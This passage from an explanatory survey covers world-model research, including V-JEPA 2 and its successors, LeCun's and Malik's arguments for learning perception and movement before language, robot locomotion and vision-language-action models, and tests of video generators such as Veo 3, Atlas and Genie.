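Predicting embeddings lets a network ignore details that it would have to predict if it worked in pixels. When a ball rolls across a lawn, a network that predicts pixels has to account for every blade of grass, and most of its error will come from details of the grass that no one could predict. A JEPA encoder can leave the grass out of its embeddings and keep the path of the ball. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. But the encoder may also leave out something important that is hard to predict, such as whether a glass near the edge of a table is about to fall.

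JEPA also leaves part of the original problem unsolved. If the ball could go left or right, V-JEPA still has to predict one embedding for each hidden block, without probabilities. *VJEPA* (2026), whose V stands for "variational", criticises the earlier models for this and adds an explicit treatment of uncertainty. LeCun had said in 2022 that representing several possible outcomes was one of the big questions.

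### What V-JEPA 2 could do

Meta published the first V-JEPA in 2024. It was especially good at distinguishing fine movements, according to *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024). V-JEPA 2 followed in June 2025. It had up to a billion weights and was trained on 22 million videos and images, up from two million for the first version.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 by training a small classifier on top of the frozen model. On Something-Something v2, a set of videos of people handling everyday objects, the classifier identified the action in 77.3% of clips. DINOv2, which learned from still images, reached 50.7%, and SigLIP 2, which learned from images with captions, reached 49.9%. The order was reversed on ImageNet, where V-JEPA 2 scored 85.1%, DINOv2 86.1% and SigLIP 2 88.0%. V-JEPA 2 had therefore learned a lot about movement from video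 that the other two had not learned from images or captions, but training with captions still gave slightly better results for naming objects.

In another test, the model has to predict the next action in a kitchen video that stops one second before the action starts. The right action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which used a language model with eight billion weights. Its accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

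Scaling up helped modestly. Training on eleven times as many videos raised the average score on six tests by 1.0 percentage point, and using about three times as many weights added another 1.5. Longer training and longer, higher-resolution clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points. Scores on these tests cannot exceed 100%, so the gains are not directly comparable with the scaling laws for text, but none of them resembles GPT-3's sudden ability to take on new tasks.

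V-JEPA 2 cannot answer questions in words, so Assran and colleagues connected it to a language model to test it on questions about videos. The combination scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, the best result for a system of its size. This was surprising because most researchers believed that a visual encoder had to learn from captions to work well with a language model. The result is good evidence that vision can be learned first and joined to language afterwards, although the language model still had to learn from text.

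#### Planning with a robot arm

LeCun said on a podcast that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). V-JEPA 2 alone cannot do this because it never learns what actions do. Assran and colleagues therefore built V-JEPA 2-AC ("action-conditioned") by freezing V-JEPA 2's encoder and training a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements.

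A person gives the system a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place. The system uses its predictor to test hundreds of possible movements and picks the one whose predicted embedding is closest to the photograph's. The arm makes that movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats. This is model predictive control, as LeCun described it in 2022, with a learned model in place of the engineer's equations.

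The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. The table compares it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements. Each figure is an average over the two laboratories, with ten attempts in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
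| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The researchers also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, an Nvidia video-generation model trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never managed to pick up an object and put it elsewhere. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and succeeded with the cup in 80% of attempts. This supports LeCun's view that a robot doesn't need to imagine every pixel. However, Nvidia had not built Cosmos for this purpose, and Cosmos was so slow that it could consider only a tenth as many movements in each round.

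These tasks are simple, and the researchers helped the system with them. For picking up and placing an object, they gave it two intermediate photographs, one of the hand holding the object and one of the object near its destination. They also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. A photograph of the finished result is an awkward way to give a robot an order, and Assran and colleagues suggest connecting the system to a language model so that people can tell it what to do. The same ability was the Facebook roadmap's first reason for starting with language.

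### Successors and a challenge from Apple

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) changed the training error to include visible blocks as well as hidden ones, which gives the embeddings more detail about where things are. Success at grasping with a real robot rose by 20 percentage points. The other gains were small, from 77.3% to 77.7% on Something-Something and from 39.7% to 40.8% on the kitchen test.

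In August, *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) made a larger change by removing the second encoder and the predictor. Its single encoder takes one full view of a clip and several small, altered crops of it, and learns to give them all similar embeddings. To prevent collapse, a second term in the error pushes the embeddings of different clips to spread out in a bell curve. This term is calculated by projecting the embeddings onto random directions and penalizing projections that don't look like a bell curve. If every clip had the same embedding, the projections would have no spread and the penalty would be high, so the method has a mathematical guarantee against collapse.

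The encoder also processes only 5% of each view's blocks during training. This saves computing and, unexpectedly, improves the result. In one experiment, ImageNet accuracy rose from 33.9% with all the blocks to 47.6% with 5% of them. On the same videos, LeVJEPA matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computing. Those comparisons used a fifth of a standard collection of clips, far less than the million hours used to train the full V-JEPA 2, so the saving could differ at that scale.

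LeCun co-wrote LeVJEPA, but its method fits oddly with his argument. All the views of a clip cover the same moments, so the encoder never has to predict what happens next. It learns which embeddings belong together, much as CLIP does with pictures and captions. A world model would still need a separate predictor on top of the encoder.

Researchers at Apple have questioned a different part of the programme, LeCun's rejection of pixel prediction. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train an encoder to predict missing pixels, then freeze it and train a second network to predict the encoder's embeddings. Because the targets no longer change, they cannot collapse. The second network did better than V-JEPA 2 for the same amount of computing, and it learned well even from a small and mediocre first encoder. Predicting embeddings was still the better final step, consistent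 with LeCun's view, but pixel prediction worked well as the first step.

### The bottle, the table and other forecasts

When LeCun gave the bottle example in 2015, Facebook's memory networks could already handle a simple version of it, but only within a tiny world of stock sentences. He wanted machines to understand ordinary text in the same way, and large language models now do. They learned from reading, without seeing a bottle, that when people move, whatever they are carrying moves with them. LeCun was right that deep learning would achieve this kind of understanding, but wrong that a machine would first need to learn about physical reality from some other source.

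LeCun made the opposite kind of forecast in the 2022 podcast. He believed that no text in the world explained that an object on a table moves with it when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. The first version of ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained only on text and could usually answer questions like this. Later models answer them easily, though they were also trained on images, and their training data may include discussions of LeCun's example.

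LeCun's premise was reasonable because, as Bisk and colleagues had pointed out, writers leave out what everyone can see. But a great deal of text implies that things on a table move with it, such as descriptions of waiters carrying drinks on trays or coffee spilling when a train brakes. A model trained to predict the next word in thousands of such passages can pick up the rule without reading a statement of it. His claim still applies to action, since a model can predict that a glass will move with the table without being able to determine how hard a robot can push before the glass falls over.

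LeCun's 2014 list of the coming decade's biggest applications was mostly accurate. By 2024 hundreds of millions of people were using dialogue systems, and Waymo was selling rides in driverless cars in a few American cities. Maintenance robots were still rare. In 2018 he suggested that convolutional networks, his most famous invention, might be obsolete within ten years. They remain in wide use, but V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers.

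### AMI Labs

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. In March 2026 his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, announced raising $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Financial Express's *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm among the backers. The company is based in Paris. Alexandre LeBrun is its chief executive, and Michael Rabbat, who helped lead the work on V-JEPA 2, is in charge of world models.

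AMI wants to build a "universal world model" as the basis for generally intelligent systems, and hopes to work with data-rich companies in manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics. The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes LeCun as saying that language models are getting really good at writing code and will find many more uses, but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

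That forecast has no date, and whether it is right depends partly on what counts as a language model. GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games and operate ordinary software, which takes the sort of planning LeCun said language models lacked. But it has learned from more than text, so he could reply that it succeeded because it is no longer only a language model. His case is stronger if human-level intelligence includes the physical skills of a ten-year-old than if it means only intellectual work.

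AMI has published research, including its part in LeVJEPA, but nothing that competes with language models at general tasks. LeBrun warned at the start that the company was beginning with fundamental research and would not have a product in three months or revenue in six. According to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*, Rabbat said at a conference in September 2026 that AMI was still in its research phase, and later added that it had no plans to announce products or a timetable.

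## Jitendra Malik's case for learning to see and move before learning to speak

Yann LeCun wants machines to learn about the world mainly by watching it. Jitendra Malik, who has taught at Berkeley since the 1980s and has also worked part-time for Meta, wants them to learn by moving around and handling things too. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, he said that between vision and language, vision was very clearly "the parent".

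### Evolution and infancy

Malik's argument starts with evolution. In Berkeley Talks' *Jitendra Malik on the sensorimotor road to artificial intelligence* (2023), he traces intelligence back about 550 million years, to the first animals that could move. Moving let them find food in new places, but only if they could perceive where to go. He sums this up with a slogan from the psychologist James Gibson: "We see in order to move and we move in order to see."

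Human ancestors began to walk upright several million years ago, which freed their hands to make tools, and their brains grew. Nobody knows exactly when language arose, but Malik thinks it came after these changes. By then, he argued in 2020, our ancestors already knew that the world consists of objects, that these have positions relative to one another, and that one event can cause another. All human languages can express space and time, and in his view those notions had to come from perceiving and acting.

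He later compressed this history into a single day. Language takes up only the last two or three minutes, according to *Grounding Language Models in the Physical World* (Pansari, 2023), a summary of a podcast with Malik. If the day begins 550 million years ago, each minute stands for about 380,000 years, so language would be roughly a million years old.

Children follow a similar order. Like LeCun, Malik used the example of a teenager learning to drive. He called sixteen-year-olds "visual geniuses" who mostly need to learn how to control the car and what traffic situations are typical. He thinks they acquired most of their visual knowledge by age two. When a mother says "this is a ball", the child connects the word to something they can see and want to throw. Children learn from books later, once they have a basic understanding of objects and people.

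### The ball and the six lessons

Malik takes much of his account of childhood from the psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser, both at Indiana University. *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (Smith and Gasser, 2005) offered builders of intelligent machines six lessons from babies.

| Lesson | What babies do |
|---|---|
| Be multimodal | They use several senses at once, and each sense helps to train the others. |
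| Be incremental | They start with few abilities, and each new one, such as crawling, changes what they can learn next. |
| Be physical | They rely on regularities in the world, such as the fact that different objects are in different places. |
| Explore | They move without a goal and discover both problems and solutions. |
| Be social | They learn from adults who respond to them and build on what they do. |
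| Learn a language | They acquire symbols, which help them form more abstract categories. |

Malik explains the first lesson with the example of a child playing with a ball. Touch gives the child a rough idea of the ball's three-dimensional shape, while sight gives a detailed but flat image. Both signals come from the same object at the same time, so the child can check one against the other. When the child holds the ball twice as far away, its image in the eye is half as wide, but the child's grip stays the same. With enough practice, the child can judge a ball's size by sight alone. This is self-supervised learning, and it doesn't require the child to know the word "ball".

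Experiments with babies support the idea that they learn things from handling objects that they don't learn from watching. Nine-month-olds have more trouble getting a toy out of a transparent box than out of an opaque one, because they reach straight for the toy and hit the wall. In one study, eight-month-olds played at home with either transparent or opaque buckets. A month later, those who had played with transparent buckets quickly found the opening in a transparent box, while the others failed. The others had probably seen plenty of windows and drinking glasses, so seeing transparent things had not been enough.

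Exploration also works better for babies than it did for the agents in OpenAI's Universe. If a ribbon connects a three-month-old's ankles to a mobile above the cot, the baby discovers within minutes that kicking moves the mobile. Every kick visibly moves it, and harder kicks move it more, whereas a random click on a web page usually achieves nothing.

However, the six lessons support learning through a body more than seeing before speaking. Smith and Gasser note that blind children develop comparable ideas of space from their other senses. They also think a baby should start in a world that includes language. Parents help by matching speech to action. For example, one parent drew out the word "pull" while pulling the tape from a toy measure. Language then "profoundly changes the learner". At 18 to 20 months, most children begin to learn four to nine words a day, partly because they have noticed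 that objects with the same name usually have the same shape.

### Whether a machine needs the same order

The order in which abilities evolved does not show which of them a machine needs first. Digestion is also older than language, but nobody thinks a machine needs it to become intelligent. The length of a stage does not measure its importance either. Writing is about 5,000 years old, which is less than a second on Malik's clock, yet people produced most of their mathematics, medicine and law in that time. There was no text for evolution to start with, but a machine can start with it and use what people with eyes and hands have already worked out and written down, as Sergey Levine observed of language models.

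Malik (2021) explained his position in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, a reply to the Stanford group that had introduced the term. Stanford CRFM's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021) defines these as models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Malik wrote that he liked this method and that his own group had pioneered a version of it with ImageNet, but he objected to the suggestion that language models could be the foundation for all of AI. He called them "castles in the air", useful but without grounding in perception and movement. He thought an AI with broad abilities would need perception, action, common-sense physics, an understanding of other minds and language tied to the physical world, and that neglecting many of these was unlikely to work. He has never claimed that AI must copy a baby step by step.

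Smith and Gasser have evidence that the order of development can matter. For example, opening kittens' eyes early disrupts the development of their sense of smell. But kittens' senses develop together in a growing brain, and an unusual order need not harm a neural network. DeepMind added vision to Flamingo's language model without changing that model's weights, so the addition could not damage what the model had already learned.

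Malik's case can be tested more directly against what he expected in 2020. He thought language would be "the hardest nut to crack". He felt he knew which problems remained in vision and robotics, but he expected language and higher cognition to present obstacles nobody had yet identified. His favourite test of language understanding was to read a novel and answer any question about it. By 2024 some language models could take in a whole novel and answer many questions about it, while robots still had trouble picking up a box. This should not have happened if language could only be built on perception and action. He might reply that the models' understanding is still hollow, but then his claim would no longer be about what a machine can do.

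### Why robots are different

Malik's reply about robots is stronger. He wrote in the abstract for an April 2023 Purdue University lecture (*PEDLS Jitendra Malik — Lecture*, 2023) that robotics had proved harder than language or vision because no store of recorded behaviour existed to learn from. A robot has to learn by trial and error "in its own specific body". A novel may mention that someone caught a ball, but it does not record how far each joint turned every hundredth of a second. Even if it did, those measurements would not work for a robot with different arms.

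This is the practical side of Moravec's paradox. Text is full of conclusions about the world but contains almost none of the signals that control a body, which is a reason for the difference that does not depend on evolution.

### Robots that learned to walk in simulation

Malik's group made up for the missing data by training robots in simulation. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a controller made of two neural networks for the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms.

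The first network chooses a target position for each of the robot's 12 motorised joints. Its inputs are the joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body, which feet are on the ground and the network's previous output. In simulation it also receives z, eight numbers that summarise conditions such as the friction of the ground, the load and the strength of the motors. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for moving forward at up to 0.35 metres a second and penalties for wasted energy, hard footfalls and slipping. When they applied the full penalties from the start, the robot learned to stand still, so they phased the penalties in. Training covered 1.2 billion time steps, or about 139 days of walking at 100 time steps a second, and took roughly 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

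A real robot can't look up the friction of the ground. But if its foot slides further than the command should have moved it, the ground is probably slippery. The second network therefore estimates z from the last half second of movement:

estimated z = φ(recent states and actions)

action = π(current state, previous action, estimated z)

Here π is the first network and φ is the second. The simulator provides the true z, so training can reduce the squared difference between z and the estimate. On the robot, the second network updates its estimate 10 times a second, and the first outputs an action 100 times a second.

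The robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts, although it had never trained on stairs, and crossed a pile of cement or pebbles in 80%. It crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. The researchers ran few real trials, with five for each of the main indoor tests. In simulation, where they could run thousands, the success rate was 52.1% without the second network, 73.5% with it and 76.2% when the first network received the true z. The second network's estimate therefore provided almost 90% of the benefit of knowing the conditions exactly.

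The A1 did all this without a camera, and sudden drops still made it fall. In *Learning Visual Locomotion with Cross-Modal Supervision*, Loquercio, Kumar and Malik (2022) added sight, much as the child learns about the ball. When a robot stands on stairs, its joint angles show how high the ground is under each foot. The researchers trained a vision network to use the camera image to predict what the joint angles would show 1.5 seconds later. After the robot had walked for less than 30 minutes in the real world, its success rate in one test rose from 40% to 100%. In these experiments movement came first and helped to train vision, so "vision-first" doesn't quite describe Malik's route.

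The group then turned to a humanoid, the 1.6-metre Digit. In *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer in simulation to choose each action based on the robot's recent movements. Digit walked outdoors for a week of full-day tests without falling. When its foot caught on a step, it lifted its legs higher and faster on the next attempts, although training had included no steps. It had no camera either, and it was better at stepping to the left than to the right. It could fall if someone pulled very hard on a cable attached to it.

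On the day of his Purdue lecture, Malik also took part in a panel on whether robotics could use the methods behind ChatGPT. His group soon gave a partial answer in *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction* (Radosavovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They trained a transformer to predict the next sensor reading and motor command in a sequence, as GPT predicts the next word. The data included simulated walks, motion capture and YouTube videos of people. The videos contain no motor commands, so the network learned only from the parts of the sequence they provided. The robot walked around San Francisco without having practiced there, and the method worked on a real robot with only 27 hours of walking data.

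These controllers show that a robot can learn a difficult physical skill without language. The 2024 controller used a method from language models but none of their knowledge. However, learning to walk did not give the controllers any wider intelligence, so they cannot fetch a cup or explain what it is for.

### Robots that start from language and images

To get robots to handle objects, many laboratories have taken the opposite route. A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model and then trains on recordings of robots, so that it produces a movement when given an image and an instruction. According to *VideoVLA* and other robot papers, starting this way greatly reduces the amount of robot data needed.

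Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, turned each part of a movement into one of 256 codes and predicted the codes as if they were words. In situations absent from its robot data, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model that was not pretrained on web data. When asked for something that could serve as a hammer, it chose a rock. But its developers found that web data had not taught it any new movements, and that it could only apply those in its robot data to new objects and requests. This is close to what one would expect from Malik's reply.

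Later models have become much more capable. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, the company Levine co-founded, showed its π0.5 model cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not trained in. Only about 400 hours of the model's training data came from mobile robots doing such work. In November 2025 the company trained a successor on its own attempts and human corrections as well. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The improvement supports Malik's point about trial and error in a particular body, but the model had first been trained on language and images.

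Long tasks remained difficult. In a late 2025 contest of 50 simulated household tasks, the winning system, built on π0.5, earned 26% of the possible score, including partial credit. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that vision-language-action models follow instructions well and cope with new objects. Their weaknesses are long tasks, new physical skills, work that depends on contact, and tasks that require the robot to remember earlier events. *IronMan* (2026) attributes part of this to pretraining with still images and text, which provide little information about how a scene changes over time.

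### Starting from video instead

World action models replace the vision-language model with a network that has learned to generate video. *VideoVLA* (2025) is an early example. Given an instruction and a camera image, such a model predicts how the scene will change and the movements that will cause the change. If the instruction is to push a cup aside, the predicted video should show the cup sliding as the hand moves, and the real arm then has to make the real cup do the same.

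The best-known result comes from DreamZero, which Nvidia announced in February 2026. Its developers reported that it did more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models on new tasks in new surroundings. *Towards Predictive, Aligned, and Scalable Robot Learning* (2026) cites DreamZero as evidence that knowledge from video carries over to robots. The result favours learning how things move before learning to control them, but DreamZero has 14 billion weights, several times as many as π0.5, so training on video may not explain all of the gain. To isolate the effect of pretraining, *GroundingPI* (2026) attaches the same action network to each kind of model and gives both the same training budget. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) similarly swaps one kind for the other within a single design.

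Using video also has drawbacks. *W2A* (2026) points out that most world action models keep running their large video network while the robot works, which slows its reactions. DreamZero managed about seven updates a second even after its developers sped it up considerably. According to *World Action Agent* (2026), these models still need robot data to connect what they have learned about motion to commands a robot can carry out. By contrast, training vision-language models to produce movements may weaken their general understanding and reasoning.

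World action models also use language. They start from video generators that learned from captioned clips and follow written instructions. The choice between the two kinds of robot model is therefore about whether to add more knowledge of movement, not whether to learn to see before learning to speak.

### General intelligence or physical skill

Malik and Deepak Pathak, who helped develop RMA and later co-founded the robotics company Skild AI, both mean the argument to cover general intelligence as well as physical skill. In TheWrap's *This Professor Has a Path Toward Human-Level AI. It Isn’t LLMs*, Pathak argues that a language model trained on every physics textbook still couldn't visualise a ball dropping from someone's hand. Perhaps it couldn't, but it can predict that the ball will fall, calculate how long that will take and write a program that animates it, and those abilities are enough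 for most intellectual work.

The case is much stronger for physical skill. The walking robots needed experience of movement but no language, and RT-2 learned no new movements from the web. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), a study of using GPT-6 to control robots, notes that both vision-language-action and world action models still depend on how well their training data covers a new situation. But a household robot still benefits from language, because someone has to tell it what to do and it has to know what a kitchen is for.

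If general AI means the ability to do most intellectual tasks, Malik's argument does not show that a machine must learn to see and move first, and language models are strong evidence that it need not. If the definition also includes repairing a car or looking after a toddler, he is probably right that reading will not be enough. The machine would then also need experience of movement, though not necessarily before learning language.

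## Video and 3D world models as a new vision-first programme

In 2024, vision researchers began to train single large models on broad video data, following the approach that Jitendra Malik had liked in language models. When OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in February 2024, it described video generation models as a possible route to simulators of the physical world. Researchers in the new vision-first programme hope that video models will gain abilities nobody planned, as language models did.

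### Learning by removing noise

Most video generators learn by diffusion, which means learning to remove noise. Developers take a clip from the training data, mix random numbers into it, and train a network to work out what they added. For each number in the clip,

noisy value = (1 − t) × original value + t × noise

error = (noise − predicted noise)²

Here t sets the amount of noise, from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.5. The network receives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If it predicts noise of −0.2, this implies a brightness of 0.6, and the squared error is 0.04. Training reduces such errors over many clips and all levels of noise. Commercial systems usually work on a compressed version of the video, and the network also receives a caption.

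The program makes a new video by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. This avoids the blur that simpler video predictors produce when, for example, a ball could roll left or right. The first step still mixes the two futures, but the starting noise tilts the mix slightly towards one of them, and later steps strengthen that tilt until the video shows one sharp ball.

The network can repair a pixel from its neighbours when there is little noise, but when there is a lot, it has to generate the objects and their movements itself, which is easier if it has learned, for example, how a ball falls. Supporters expect video generators to learn physics for this reason, just as language models learned facts that help them predict the next word.

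Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind makes a related argument in the August 2026 white paper by Kataoka and colleagues. A network that only has to label photographs can recognise a cow by the grass around it, but a generator can't take this shortcut because it also has to draw the cow with the right shape, texture and shadow.

Vincent Sitzmann, who works on world models at MIT, told Woods (*The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, 2026) that a transformer trained only to predict the next pixels soon produces images that look like noise. His group's method, Diffusion Forcing, combines noise removal with the step-by-step generation used in language models, so that a video can continue without breaking down.

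### The Veo 3 study

Google built Veo 3, announced in May 2025, to make short films. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it could also do visual tasks it had not been trained to do. For each task, Veo 3 received a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, then generated eight seconds of video. For a maze, the instruction was to slide a red circle along the white path to a green circle. For finding the edges in a photograph, the instruction described an animation in which the outlines turn black and everything else fades away.

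The researchers tried 62 tasks 12 times each and judged the results themselves. The table gives a selection.

| Task | Successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 12 |
| Show two robot hands opening a jar | 12 |
| Show what happens when a hand lets go of a rock in water | 10 |
| The same with a bottle cap | 7 |
| Show objects falling on the Moon | 6 |
| Show each step of rolling a burrito | 3 |
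| Lead a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 2 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 |

Some of the successes look better than they are. In one task, a person had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person did this with a tool in 11 of the 12 videos, but something passed through the glass in all but one of them.

Seven tasks were measured more strictly, several of them by counting a success if any of ten attempts worked. By that standard, Veo 3 solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes, while Veo 2, announced five months earlier, solved 14%. But allowing ten attempts also raises the success rate of random guessing. In another test, Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a picture, which contained between one and nine. It produced the right number within ten attempts 93% of the time, but random guessing would have done so 69% of the time.

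Veo 3 also made elementary mistakes about physics. A glass fell to the floor without breaking, then righted itself. A golf ball went through a vase neck too narrow for it. The model could not tie two ropes together, fold a T-shirt or move balls in the directions shown by arrows.

Wiedemer and colleagues argue that Veo 3's scores are a lower bound, because they depend so much on the wording of the instructions. When the model had to complete a random coloured pattern symmetrically, its success rate ranged from 4% to 68% depending on the wording. It also tends to keep a scene moving after it has finished the task, so the researchers sometimes gave it a spinning colour wheel to animate instead. Better instructions would not fix everything, though. On puzzles that required reflecting or rotating an object, Veo 3 did worse than chance, and taking the majority answer from ten attempts made the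 results even worse, which suggests a consistent error.

The study compares Veo 3 with GPT-3, which also did worse than specialised systems on many tasks but could attempt nearly all of them. The comparison is fair for the range of tasks, at least within vision. But GPT-3 could already write usable paragraphs, while a generated video in which a tool passes through glass is of little use to a robot.

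### Later tests of reasoning and physics

Other researchers soon repeated the experiment. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning and found it "not yet reliable" on its own. The model did fairly well when objects had to stay consistent over a short time, but had trouble with long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. *V-ReasonBench* (2025) compared six leading video models by scoring the last frame of each video, and found that models that produced good pictures did not necessarily reason well. *Thinking with Video* (2025) reported that video models could also tackle problems stated in text, and that they improved when researchers gave them examples or combined several attempts.

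Two other studies tested models' grasp of physics more directly. In 2024 a group led by Bingyi Kang at ByteDance trained video generators on simulated balls and blocks, so the researchers knew which laws applied and what the models had seen. The models predicted familiar kinds of motion almost perfectly but failed when, for example, an object moved at a speed outside the training range. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, judging similarity by colour before shape. A ball could turn into a square if only squares had been that colour in training. In January 2025 a Google DeepMind team that included Geirhos compared generated videos with films of real experiments and found that the models' understanding of physics was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked.

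Both studies are older than Veo 3, and Kang's models were small. But they show why a convincing video is weak evidence of physical understanding. The web contains so many videos of falling cups that a model can generate another one without learning a rule that also applies to unfamiliar objects.

### Fei-Fei Li and spatial intelligence

In November 2025, Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, published the best-known case for this programme, *From Words to Worlds*. The essay called language models "wordsmiths in the dark", fluent but without experience of the world they describe. Li argued that AI needs spatial intelligence, by which she means the ability to understand, imagine and act in three-dimensional space. Like Malik, she pointed out that animals could sense and move long before they could speak. She also thinks spatial intelligence supports human reasoning, even about the most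 abstract subjects.

Her historical examples only partly support that last claim. Eratosthenes needed a spatial picture of sunlight falling on a sphere to work out the size of the Earth from shadows in two Egyptian cities. But once someone has described that picture and measured an angle of about 7 degrees, the rest is arithmetic, because the Earth's circumference is about 51 times (360/7) the distance between the cities. A language model can do this calculation and explain the geometry because people have written both down. It is harder to say whether a system without spatial experience would have thought of the method.

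Li wants a world model to generate worlds with consistent geometry and physics, accept many kinds of input (from text to gestures), and predict what happens after an action. She considers finding a training task for such models as simple as next-token prediction an open problem, but Geirhos thinks video generation is already a good enough task.

#### Her claims about language models

Li wrote that leading multimodal language models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and that they could not navigate mazes or predict basic physics.

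The claim about mazes was too strong even when it was made. In the Veo 3 study, published two months earlier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with text input solved small mazes more often than Veo 3 did. It generally struggled with image input, and even with text it did worse than Veo 3 on 9-by-9 mazes. GPT-6 Astra's later success at ARC-AGI-3 also counts against the claim, since many of those games involve finding a way around a grid. However, models can receive those grids as numbers, so the result is better evidence of spatial reasoning than of visual perception.

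The claim about chance was closer to the truth, though also exaggerated. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45% on VSI-Bench, the test about filmed rooms, above the 34% it would get by always giving the most common answer. Li's broader claim, that AI's spatial abilities were far from human level, still held in early 2026, as Gemini 3 Pro's result on the BabyVision puzzles showed. Language models could already solve many textbook physics problems in 2025, but predicting from a picture how a real stack of objects will fall is a different skill.

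#### World Labs

Li had founded World Labs with three colleagues in early 2024 to build world models. Its first product, *Marble*, was released in November 2025. It creates 3D worlds from text, pictures, video or rough layouts, and designers can export these worlds to other software. CNA's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* reported a large investment in the company the following February, with the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia among the backers.

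A more general model followed in September 2026. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. Like a language model, Atlas generates what comes next from the material in its context, but it also stores the camera position for each image. In one demonstration, it drew an aerial view from a single photograph of a garden, showing the garden accurately but inventing everything around it. Adding a photograph of the cottage next door made the cottage accurate too, and adding a third, of the main house, made the entire scene accurate. Atlas can also produce a minute of video, whereas Li had complained in her essay that generated videos often became incoherent after a few seconds.

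*AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported in September that AMD had agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares. The purchase closed on 13 November, and Li became AMD's chief scientist, according to Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026). The price shows that AMD values the technology, but AMD wants it partly to design better chips and compete with Nvidia in robotics, and neither goal requires the technology to lead to general AI.

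Some researchers share Li's preference for 3D data. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply to Sitzmann, doubts that ordinary video can teach a robot to use its hands, because such video contains too little information about contact. It also notes that some 3D generators learned from fewer than a million objects, while video generators need millions of hours of footage. The comparison is only suggestive, because a model that generates single objects has much less to learn than one that generates whole scenes with people in them.

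### Worlds that agents can enter

An interactive video generator comes closer to the definition of a world model than an ordinary one because it produces the next frame in response to what a user does, rather than determining everything that happens in the clip.

DeepMind's first Genie, from February 2024, learned to simulate a controllable game from about 30,000 hours of video of platform games, without a record of which buttons the players had pressed. One part of the system assigned one of eight codes to the change between successive frames. Another part predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Because there were so few codes, they came to represent the changes most useful for prediction, such as moving left or jumping. A user could then control the character by choosing a code at each step.

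Genie 3, from August 2025, generated more realistic worlds from written descriptions, at 24 frames a second, and kept them consistent for a few minutes. When DeepMind opened it to paying customers in January 2026, it limited each visit to 60 seconds because of the computing required. Mynavi News' *Google DeepMind、生成AIの次段階「ワールドモデル」を体験できる研究プロトタイプ公開* (2026) reported that realism, physics and the control of characters still needed work. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor in October with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. The new model opened to subscribers in November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

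Memory has been a persistent weakness of such systems, one Sitzmann calls the "goldfish problem". In Oasis, an imitation of the game Minecraft generated entirely by a video model, a player could turn away from a mountain and turn back to find it gone. Atlas reduces this problem by tying each image to a position in space.

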